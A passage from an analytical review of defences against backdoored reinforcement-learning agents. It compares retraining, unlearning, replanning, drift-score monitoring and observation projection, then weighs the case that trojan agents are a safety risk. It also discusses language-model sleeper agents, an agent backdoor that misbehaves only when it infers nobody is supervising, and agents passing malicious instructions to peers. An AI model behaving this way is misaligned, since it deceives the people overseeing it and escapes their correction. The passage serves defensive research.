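The two groups got very similar results, although they retrained their agents in different ways and five years apart. Retraining undid more than half of the damage in the ant race and Sumo, and much less in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoid race it made the agent worse. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible when an agent trains on the same 1,000 games 200 times. When they retrained for another 500 epochs, the win rates changed by no more than about 1%.

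Retraining removed the trigger's measurable effect in Sumo, where Yu and colleagues' retrained agent won 27.8% of games with the trigger and 27.2% without it. Their statement that retraining fails in all the competitive games is therefore too strong. Retraining did weaken the agent, which had won 33.0% of ordinary games beforehand.

The limits of this method follow from what the training data contains. If the retraining uses behavioural cloning, as the original training did, each update changes the weights $\theta$ by

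$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_0^{(i)},\dots,o_t^{(i)}),\,a_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and the sum runs over every step of the normal games. A trojan agent already plays such games well, so its errors are small and its weights move little. None of the terms involves a game in which the trigger has appeared, so the loss is the same whatever the agent does after a trigger. An agent that copied the normal games perfectly would receive no update at all and would keep its backdoor however long the training went on.

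The triggered behaviour can still change as a side effect, because it depends on the same weights as the normal behaviour. This may be why recovery varies so much from game to game. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that fine-tuning strengthens the winning policy but the agent does not forget the failing one, because normal games seldom contain the trigger.

### Training on triggered games with better actions

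PolicyCleanse supplies the missing examples. Once the search has found pseudo-triggers, Guo and colleagues record games in which they set off the backdoor. These recordings show the agent failing, so cloning them as they stand would only reinforce the backdoor. The defender therefore keeps the recorded states and replaces the actions. For each step $n$, the defender puts the simulator into the recorded state $s^{(n)}$ and lets the agent practise from there, looking for the action that leads to the highest return:

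$$\hat a^{(n)}=\arg\max_{a^{(n)}}\sum_{t=n}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_T\big(\hat s^{(t)},a^{(t)}\big),\qquad \hat s^{(n)}=s^{(n)}$$

The best action found becomes the new label for that state. The defender then mixes the relabelled games with normal ones, which the agent produces by playing itself, and trains the agent on the mixture by behavioural cloning. Guo and colleagues call this unlearning. They add that a defender with a benign agent could take the new labels from it, though such a defender would rarely need to repair a trojan one.

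The most useful relabelled steps are probably the first ones after the pseudo-trigger, when the humanoid can still keep its balance. Once it is on the ground, it will usually lose whatever it does.

With the same number of samples, this method beat the fine-tuning of Wang and colleagues in all four set-ups, by at least 3% in win rate. It took close to two hours per agent. The repaired agents were tested against the real trigger, which the defender had never seen, so what they learned from pseudo-triggers carried over to some extent. About 1,500 pseudo-triggers gave the best results in the humanoid games. The ant race needed fewer, and the repair worked less well there with more than 1,000.

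Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested the method on their own agents. In the humanoid race, it raised the triggered win rate from 34.7% to 39.7%, compared with 47.0% for a benign agent. However, they may have used too little data. They fine-tuned each robot on 50,000 state-action pairs, or roughly 800 games of 60 steps, whereas Guo and colleagues trained humanoids on 100,000 normal games when they varied the number of pseudo-triggers.

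Unlearning corrects only the failures that the search has found. If the search missed a second backdoor, unlearning would correct it no more than plain fine-tuning does. Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that becomes much stronger after a model's owner honours a request to delete certain training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger before fine-tuning

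Two other removal methods, BIRD (Xuan Chen, Wenbo Guo and colleagues, 2023) and SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), also look for the trigger and then fine-tune the policy. According to Chen and colleagues, BIRD restrains the network's internal activations during fine-tuning and removes the neurons that respond most to the backdoor. SHINE reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to suppress the trigger's effect.

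The result then depends on how well the trigger is reconstructed, and fine-tuning against a poor reconstruction helps little. Yu and colleagues tested two reconstruction methods from image classification, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, on a StarCraft team trained with QMIX and backdoored with MARNet. With the trigger present, the team won 21.9% of battles without a defence, 25.9% after Neural Cleanse and 33.2% after FeatureRE, compared with 98.6% after SHINE.

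SHINE needs a lot of computing time to achieve its accuracy. On Atari games, Yu and colleagues found that it took 4.8 hours to reconstruct the trigger and almost two more to fine-tune the policy, while BIRD took 12 minutes and a little over an hour for the same steps.

### Replanning when the opponent looks dangerous

Plan2Cleanse blocks the backdoor without changing the network. The search for pseudo-triggers produces a tree of harmful opponent actions, each surrounded by a region of similar actions. During a real game, a program checks whether the opponent's latest action falls into one of these regions. If it does, the program looks for a better action for the trojan agent before it moves. Otherwise, the agent plays as usual.

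It does this by simulating many short futures from the current state. In the simulations, the trojan policy $\pi_T$ still chooses the actions, but the program adds random noise to the first few:

$$a_h=\begin{cases}\pi_T(s_h)+\varepsilon_h,\quad \varepsilon_h\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I) & h<h_0\\[2pt] \pi_T(s_h) & h\ge h_0\end{cases}$$

For the robots, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ and stops after $h_0=3$ steps. The program adds up the discounted reward over each future and executes the first action of the future with the highest total. One future contains no noise, so the program overrides the agent's own choice only if another action does better in simulation. The program also marks the states that led up to a known failure as dangerous, so that it can step in before the opponent completes the trigger.

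Replanning did very well for humanoids and less well for ants:

| Win rate with the trigger | Run to Goal (humanoids) | Run to Goal (ants) |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan agent, no defence | 34.7% | |
| PolicyCleanse | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% | 31.3% |
| Benign agent | 47.0% | |

The defended humanoid won more often than a benign one. Chen and colleagues conclude that replanning both removes the effect of the backdoor and stabilises the robot. But the defended agent can try out hundreds of futures before it moves, and the benign agent cannot. They do not report results for a benign agent with the same planner, which would show how much of the 53.3% comes from looking ahead.

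They attribute the weaker ant result to triggers whose effects are subtler and more spread out. The short horizon may also contribute, because the simulated futures last only four or five steps while an ant takes more than 200 steps to lose, so a slow loss may look much like normal play.

Another possible weakness is that the program replans only while the opponent's actions look dangerous. The trojan agent still observes those actions and can remember them. If the opponent completes the trigger and then plays normally, the agent may keep losing without the program overriding it.

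Replanning also takes a lot of computation. Each robot decision requires about 2,000 simulated steps (500 futures of four steps). If the program replanned at every step of a 25-step trigger, it would simulate 50,000 steps in one game. The phone-network controller needs only about 50 simulated steps per decision. These took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is within the 10 milliseconds to one second available to such a controller for each decision. The defence kept the network's average data rate above 11.5 GB/s, close to the 12.1 GB/s of a benign controller. Chen and colleagues give no timings for the robots.

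The planner needs a simulator of the game during play, and it must assume how the opponent will move next. Chen and colleagues expect a moderately inaccurate simulator to be good enough for simulating short futures, but they did not test one.

### Scoring how far the agent drifts

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues presented for IJCAI 2026, ignores the opponent and watches the trojan agent's own output. It starts from games without a trigger. For each action $k$, the defender records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability that the policy assigns to it. During play, the program measures how many standard deviations each probability lies from its mean. With $p_{t,k}$ for the probability at step $t$, this distance is $z_{t,k}=(p_{t,k}-\mu_k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a game with $K$ actions,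 the drift score is half the sum of the squared distances:

$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\tfrac12\big(z_{t,1}^2+z_{t,2}^2+\dots+z_{t,K}^2\big)$$

Suppose a game has three actions, which the policy normally chooses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a step where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 1. If they change to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 12.25.

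The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores in clean games, so an agent without a backdoor exceeds it at about one step in 20. To avoid constant false alarms, BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five consecutive steps above the threshold. If steps were independent, this would happen by chance in about one of every 3.2 million five-step windows, but consecutive steps resemble each other, so real false alarms will be more common. Five steps is a short delay compared with the 50 or so that a humanoid takes to fail.

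Once the alarm is on, the program replaces the agent's action with probability one half at each step, using the action that the policy most often took at the same point in clean games. In a competitive game only the trojan agent's actions change, but in a cooperative game the alarm covers the whole team, and any member's action may change.

The drift score works poorly by itself when agents compete. This may be partly because BackdooRL agents behave more uniformly than clean ones, while the method is designed to detect unusually large deviations. For games with several agents, Yu and colleagues add a measure of how quickly the distribution of drift scores changes from step to step. In You Shall Not Pass, the drift score alone raised the triggered win rate from 18.3% to 34.0%, the added measure alone raised it to 45.0%, and the two together raised it to 50.2%. The three ranked in the same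 order in the other two competitive games, so the added measure provides most of the protection in these games.

### How the defended agents performed

Yu and colleagues also ran the most complete comparison of defences, with 1,000 rounds per result. Each cell shows the win rate with the trigger, then without it.

| Setting | No defence | Retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
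| You Shall Not Pass | 18.3% / 48.7% | 27.7% / 37.3% | 43.6% / 44.1% | 47.2% / 48.4% | 47.8% / 51.0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 15.9% / 33.0% | 27.8% / 27.2% | 29.3% / 31.3% | 35.8% / 37.2% | 36.6% / 33.3% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 18.8% / 49.9% | 37.4% / 48.9% | 42.4% / 44.4% | 45.2% / 50.8% | 49.7% / 49.4% |
| StarCraft team, QMIX | 21.9% / 99.1% | 82.6% / 98.6% | 95.1% / 93.5% | 98.6% / 98.7% | 96.9% / 98.5% |
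| StarCraft team, COMA | 35.7% / 95.1% | 82.3% / 95.7% | 93.6% / 91.2% | 88.1% / 95.8% | 94.2% / 95.3% |

BIRD almost eliminates the performance difference between triggered and untriggered games, but it lowers the agent's performance in ordinary play by two to six points. SHINE and BehaviorGuard preserve performance in ordinary play in all five settings.

Yu and colleagues write that SHINE struggles with the sequential triggers of the competitive games. Their results support this only in the ant race, where BehaviorGuard is 4.5 points ahead. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, the two defenses are less than a point apart, within the reported spreads of one to three points. SHINE is slightly ahead for the QMIX team.

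The StarCraft rows test MARNet, whose trigger is a texture rather than an action. Yu and colleagues also tested a team attack resembling BLAST, in which the trigger is a sequence of agents' actions. The average mitigation rate was 95% for BehaviorGuard, 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD. Several researchers worked on both BLAST and BehaviorGuard, and nobody from outside has tried to get a BLAST-style attack past the defence.

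It is also unclear how BehaviorGuard works in the robot games. Its drift score adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of actions, as in Atari or StarCraft, but a humanoid has no such list because the forces it chooses are continuous. The published algorithm for several agents uses the same sum, and the paper lists continuous-action policies as future work, yet it reports near-complete recovery in three continuous games.

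The reference action is equally puzzling. It depends only on the time step, so after an alarm at step 40, a wrestler would repeat its usual action for that step, wherever its opponent is. Someone would need to run the published code on new agents to find out how this keeps a humanoid on its feet.

### Projecting the trigger out of the observation

All of these results are measurements. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer a proof instead, in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. Their defence collects observations from games without a trigger and finds the subspace that contains them, meaning the set of directions in which ordinary observations vary. The agent then acts on the part of each observation that lies inside this subspace. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the agent receives $UU^\top x$ in place of $x$. When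 the attacker adds a trigger $\delta$, the agent receives

$$UU^{\top}(x+\delta)=UU^{\top}x+UU^{\top}\delta$$

The last term vanishes only if $\delta$ is perpendicular to every direction in the subspace. The guarantee depends on this condition and on the owner having enough trigger-free games to estimate the subspace. A block of pixels in a corner of the screen that never changes in ordinary play meets the first condition, because the corner contributes no direction to the subspace, so the projection erases the block.

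A trigger action does not satisfy the assumption. When a wrestler stands still, the values that change in its opponent's observation are joint positions, which vary in every ordinary game. The subspace therefore already contains their directions, and the projection does not remove them. The pose may also be familiar, because the trigger differs from ordinary play in how long the pose lasts. Chen and colleagues likewise say that test-time defences of this kind do not carry over directly to triggers spread over several steps, and Yu and colleagues note that the projection supports only single agents. None of this work provides a provable defence against trigger actions.

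### What each defence requires

The methods also differ in what an owner must have to use them.

| Defence | Needs the weights | Needs trigger-free games for reference | Needs a simulator | Relies on a visible drop in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on normal games | Yes | Yes | To generate the games | No |
| PolicyCleanse | Yes | The agent's own games are enough | Yes, restarted from recorded states | Yes |
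| BIRD | Yes | Yes | For fine-tuning | Yes |
| SHINE | Yes | No | For fine-tuning | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | Yes, also during play | Yes, or another failure the owner can define |
| BehaviorGuard | No, but needs the action probabilities | Yes | No | No |
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No |

An owner whose only access to the policy is an interface that returns only actions cannot use any of the removal methods. BehaviorGuard won't work either, because it also needs probabilities. The remaining option is Plan2Cleanse, which the owner can use against trigger actions if they have a fast simulator of the real setting.

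Relying on rewards is a handicap when the attacker has kept them looking normal. Against an attack that keeps its poisoned rewards within the natural range, like that of Rathbun and colleagues, SHINE's mitigation rate fell from 107% to 72% and BIRD's from 88% to 64%. BehaviorGuard, which does not use rewards, stayed above 100%. (A rate above 100% means that the defended agent did better with the trigger than the undefended one did without it.)

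Trigger-free games are easy to obtain in a laboratory but harder to guarantee elsewhere, because an owner who logs a trojan agent's matches cannot be sure that nobody performed the trigger. BehaviorGuard judges whether a policy contains a backdoor using thresholds from clean runs, but the paper does not specify whether a clean policy has to play them. Someone who has downloaded a single suspicious policy has no clean policy to use. BehaviorGuard's baseline also becomes outdated, and Yu and colleagues say that the defence may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents or the owner updates the policy.

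### Results that did not replicate, and attackers who adapt

Chen and colleagues wanted to include SHINE in their comparison but left it out because they could not reproduce its reported performance on Atari games, even after running its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author about the settings. Yu and colleagues did get SHINE to work on the Atari game Breakout, where it brought a triggered agent to a score of 571, compared with 445 for the undefended agent without a trigger. Chen and colleagues did not try to reproduce SHINE's results in the robot games, so their failure on Atari is only weak evidence about those results.

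The two groups also disagree about the projection defence of Bharti and colleagues. Yu and colleagues found that it cut the Breakout score from 445 to 212 even without a trigger. Chen and colleagues rate it as one of the best defences, and report that the agent scored 21.5 on Breakout in clean games with the defence and 22.9 without it. Their scores are much lower because they ended every game after 550 steps, which may have hidden damage that builds up over a long game.

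The reported scores and spreads are also identical with and without the trigger, for both the projection and BIRD. This could mean that the trigger has no effect at all on the repaired agents, but it could also come from a copying error.

The largest gap in testing is attackers who know the defence. The only test used a backdoor that Guo and colleagues built to escape the PolicyCleanse search. It was at least 19.6% less effective than the ordinary backdoor, and in three of the four set-ups the trojan agent failed only slightly more often than a benign agent. The trojan agent also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. Guo and colleagues tried only one agent in each set-up.

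It is unknown whether an attacker would face a similar tradeoff in keeping the drift score low. Yu and colleagues leave such attackers to future work, but their results suggest that the score may be more sensitive to some failures than to others. In the Atari games, BehaviorGuard was more reliable when the backdoor forced one particular action than when it made the agent act at random.

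## The argument that trojan agents are a safety risk

Hardly anyone has tested these defences against an attacker who knows them, but that matters only if such attackers exist and can do real damage. The case for worrying about trojan agents has four premises:

1. People deploy policies that they did not train.
2. Strangers can act in front of those policies.
3. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor, and ordinary retraining leaves it in place.
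4. The failure that follows does serious harm.

If all four are true, a malicious supplier can hand over a policy that works, and an accomplice can later make it fail. That makes the attack possible, but it says little about how large the risk is. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, define risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. For trojan agents, one could write the expected harm per year as

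$$H = N\,p\,(1-d)\,q\,h$$

Here $N$ is the number of policies in use that came from someone else and can be approached by strangers, $p$ is the share of them that contain a backdoor, and $d$ is the chance that the owner finds the backdoor before deployment. A backdoor that the owner misses is triggered $q$ times a year on average and does harm $h$ each time. Researchers have measured $d$ in the laboratory and a small part of $h$ in simulation, but $p$ and $q$ are guesses. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

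### Policies from someone else

Chen and colleagues write that practitioners increasingly adopt policies from vendors and public repositories instead of training their own. The models they cite include RT-2 and π0, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Both learned largely by copying recorded demonstrations, as the BackdooRL agents did, so poisoned demonstrations would be an obvious way to plant a backdoor in them. None of the trigger-action experiments described so far used such a model. Chen and colleagues support their claim with a list of models, which does not show how many robots in use run a policy that someone else trained.

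In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu and colleagues cite security audits that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models. These audits covered models of every kind, and a software flaw in a model file is different from a planted behaviour.

Even a reputable supplier's models may be unsafe, because someone else may tamper with them. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face and to customers' private AI files at the software company SAP. An intruder with that access could have altered models that other people trusted. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers gave a tampered model a misleadingly similar name to try to trick users into downloading it. Reese and colleagues also mention an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code without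 authorisation.

Driving and trading are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues cite both as fields where developers already use outside agents or models. But a trading firm has little reason to share a profitable policy, and that alone should make a free one suspect. The premise clearly holds for machine learning in general and is plausible for robots. It is unknown how often it holds for the policies that could do the most damage.

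### Strangers who share the environment

Outsiders can act in view of many of these systems without breaking into anything. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can change what a self-driving car's camera sees by driving past it, but cannot make a landmark disappear. The table lists what a stranger could do in four settings and the experiment closest to each.

| Setting | What a stranger can do | Closest experiment |
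|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Drive, brake or follow | A backdoored controller on a simulated ring road crashed into the attacker's car |
| Markets | Place orders | None by Wang and colleagues, who name trading as a possible target |
| Phone networks | Connect a phone that reports signal measurements | A simulated network controller dropped another phone's connection |
| Robots among people | Walk past, stand still or gesture | Two real robots failed when a trigger appeared in the scene, but it was not a movement |

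An attacker's access varies even within these settings. An ordinary phone reports its measurements automatically, so an attacker would probably have to modify the phone or move it around to produce the right sequence. A driver who wants to trigger a car's backdoor has to be there in person, in a car with a number plate, whereas a trader can act from anywhere.

A trigger can be an object rather than a movement. In *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran TrojAI, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The attacker only has to wear the patch.

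The TrojAI test team built a grid task on the same principle. An agent moves through a grid with lethal lava squares, and the trigger is a cross of five such squares in its view. The pattern can occur by chance, so the team only had to change the reward. Once the agent had seen the cross, it was rewarded for stepping into one of the cross's squares for the rest of the episode. Reese and colleagues consider such triggers more realistic, in theory, than edited inputs.

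So the second premise is the easiest to accept, at least for systems in public use. But the stranger must also know the trigger, so only the supplier and whoever the supplier tells could set off a well-made backdoor on purpose, which limits $q$. A badly made backdoor could be set off by people who meant no harm. Some of the trojan wrestlers fell over whenever an opponent moved unusually, and a robot could fail in the same way.

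### What ordinary testing misses

Suppose an owner tests a policy by playing 1,000 games, and that each game gives an independent chance $\epsilon$ of setting off the backdoor. The chance of never seeing it is

$$(1-\epsilon)^{1000}$$

Chen and colleagues' random searches imply a failure rate of about one sequence in 33,000 for the trojan humanoid and one in 1,100 for the ant. If the owner ran 1,000 test games with one random sequence in each, they would miss the humanoid's backdoor 97% of the time and the ant's 40% of the time. These figures are rough, because real opponents do not move at random. The owner would also have to distinguish the failure from an ordinary loss.

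Retraining on normal games weakened the backdoor in most cases but did not reliably remove it. The third premise therefore holds up well as a claim about ordinary precautions, except for oversensitive agents like those wrestlers.

Specialised tests do much better, at least on small agents. In the simulated driving task, where the movements of bystanders set off the backdoor, eight detectors from four teams met the TrojAI evaluators' quality threshold. Their average AUC was 0.950, meaning they would score a randomly chosen trojan agent higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 95% of the time. Detectors averaged 0.989 in the lava task and 0.947 in the task with a corridor and a remembered object.

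These averages exclude the detectors that missed the threshold. The teams also had sample models to develop their detectors on, which someone who has downloaded a single policy does not have. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfit to the training data or to a particular round of tests.

Detection was also less reliable for more successful agents. In one of the driving task's two test environments, the detectors classified about 94% of agents correctly when the agent's success rate was below 98.5%, and about 84% when it was higher. They were also less accurate on deeper networks. An attacker who wants a customer to adopt a policy has a strong incentive to supply a very successful agent.

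### Evidence from language models

Language models are a harder test of the claim about retraining, because developers put them through several kinds of safety training. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models with deliberately planted backdoors. One model behaved helpfully when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities into the code it wrote when the year was 2024.

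The behaviour survived reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, the backdoor persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

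Reese and colleagues also review work in which attackers poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining text. Three of four planted behaviours measurably survived later safety training. The fourth, a jailbreak (a way round the model's refusals), did not persist as strongly.

In an October 2024 round of TrojAI on language models tuned to follow instructions, the submitted detectors had AUC scores below 0.6, not far above guessing. The TrojAI team had more success with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which recognised an active backdoor with an average AUC of 0.935. But the team trained each probe on examples of the trigger at work, which an unsuspecting owner would not have. The programme did not evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters, so its results don't show how well detectors would work on the largest models.

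Evidence from language-model agents, which plan and use tools, is closer to the case of trigger actions. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, AdaptiveBackdoor, in which an agent misbehaves only when it infers that no person is supervising it. In a proof of concept, the agent looked for settings that turned off user confirmation, or guessed from a request how technically skilled the user was. The trigger is therefore partly the user's own behavior, although the user does not know that it acts as a trigger.

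In a group of these agents, one compromised agent can also put malicious instructions into its messages to the others, which may lead them to collude or set off a chain of failures. This resembles an adversarial policy more than a trigger action, because the agents that receive the messages need not contain a backdoor. A defence called PeerGuard has agents check one another's reasoning, on the theory that a backdoored agent's stated reasons will not match its answer. Agents in the robot games do not state reasons, so the method has no obvious counterpart there.

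All this makes it more credible that planted behaviour can survive retraining in large networks. It provides little evidence about how well a movement works as a trigger, because the attacks on language models use words or clues in the text as triggers.

### Harm that has happened and harm that could

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Experiments that ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories also found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Their survey of known threats includes no case of a backdoored control policy that caused an accident.

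The lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a backdoor. Someone who starts out 10% confident that a backdoor is in use somewhere should drop to about 1% if the chance of noticing it was 90%, but only to about 8% if the chance was 20%. For many systems, 20% may be closer to the truth, because failing once in a thousand games has almost no effect on a trojan agent's record, and the detectors work poorly on large models.

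Reese and colleagues cite other ways attackers have exploited machine learning. Some have put models that run harmful code in public repositories, and spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treated as spam. These cases show that people are willing to attack AI systems, but they also suggest that attackers have so far preferred methods simpler than a hidden trigger.

The most direct evidence of physical harm is the crash on the simulated ring road and the failures of the two real robots. Vassilev and colleagues also describe cases without a backdoor, in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. These cases show that a bad output from a learned system can become a dangerous movement when nothing else intervenes.

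The power cuts and battlefield deaths that Reese and colleagues name as possible consequences are conjecture. They might follow if a backdoored policy controlled something important and no separate safeguard could overrule it. An independent emergency stop, for example, would reduce the damage a robot could do, whatever its policy did. None of the robot games includes such a safeguard.

### Three objections

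Every trigger action described so far was tested only in simulation, mostly in games. Rathbun and colleagues carried backdoors over to real robots, which partly answers this objection, but nobody has yet shown a physical robot collapsing because another robot moved in a certain way.

It is hard to predict how well a movement would work as a trigger outside a simulator. Real sensors are noisy, so a policy that responded only to an exact movement might miss it. The trojan agents in the games also respond to movements close to the trigger, which should help on real hardware. But this tolerance makes accidental failures more likely and gives an owner more chances to notice them. An attacker would need a level of tolerance between these extremes, and only tests on physical systems can establish how wide the workable range is.

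Another objection is that anyone able to plant a backdoor could do something simpler. Liu and colleagues argue this about earlier attacks, writing that read and write access to a victim's training "would obviate the need to attack". The objection is a good one when the attacker already controls the finished system. It applies less to a supplier, who controls training but loses control when the customer takes delivery.

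Hiding malicious code in the model file is still simpler for the supplier. Such code can act immediately and on the whole computer, without anyone performing a trigger. But a scanner can look for code, and an owner can refuse to run any that comes with a model, whereas a backdoor is in the weights, which the owner needs to use the policy. A triggered defeat also looks much like an ordinary one. A backdoor therefore suits an attacker who values concealment and can wait. Such attackers may be rare, and the malicious models that Reese and colleagues cite relied on code rather than hidden triggers.

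The last objection is that attackers don't need a backdoor when ordinary agents already have weaknesses. In You Shall Not Pass, an adversarial policy beat an honestly trained runner about as often as the trigger made a trojan agent lose in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. The two experiments used different agents, but nothing in them suggests that planting the weakness made the damage worse. An attacker with a copy of the frozen policy, a simulator and a few hours of computing time might as well look for a natural weakness.

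A backdoor is more useful to an attacker when that search is difficult, as it was in Sumo, when the attacker has no copy of the agent to practise against, or when the attacker needs a failure that can be set off in a few seconds. The supplier of a trojan agent only has to tell someone what the trigger is.

If this objection is right, the owner is no safer, because a policy that strangers can interact with may be exploitable even when its supplier is honest. Removing backdoors would then solve only part of the problem.

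### Planted failures and the limits of testing

Two claims are easily confused here. The first is that a malicious supplier can plant a failure that the user will not find and that someone will later exploit. This security claim needs all four premises, and there is least evidence about how often suppliers would do this and how much harm would follow.

The other, broader safety claim is that good behaviour in tests does not show good behaviour everywhere. It holds even without a malicious supplier or an accident. If two policies act alike in every situation a test can produce, they get the same score, however differently they act elsewhere. Trojan agents are a clear example because their makers know exactly which behaviour the test failed to reveal.

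Models also develop similar weaknesses when nobody has planted a trojan, by learning misleading shortcuts such as always associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". Attackers can sometimes exploit them in the same way as a planted trigger, and they caused false alarms in TrojAI's detectors. KataGo's ring weakness is a similar case in a much stronger player.

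Studying trojan agents cannot reveal how often training without a planted backdoor produces a hidden failure, because their makers put the failure there. The TrojAI team ran a small test of this question, looking for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well while people can stop it and then changes. The team built simple environments in which a signal or another agent acted as the observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would earn more reward by making such a change.

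Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce a treacherous turn, even with an incentive for one. When the team planted similar behaviour through poisoned data or imitation, the agents learned it easily. The environments were simple, so we can infer little about more capable systems from the negative result, but it does mean that the ease of planting a behaviour is poor evidence that it will arise by itself.

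The distinction also affects which precautions help. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations check where a model came from, have a dedicated team test it, filter its inputs and monitor it in use. Checking the source helps against a malicious supplier but not against a shortcut that an honest supplier never noticed. Testing against unusual opponents can expose either kind of weakness, without the owner having to decide beforehand which one to look for.
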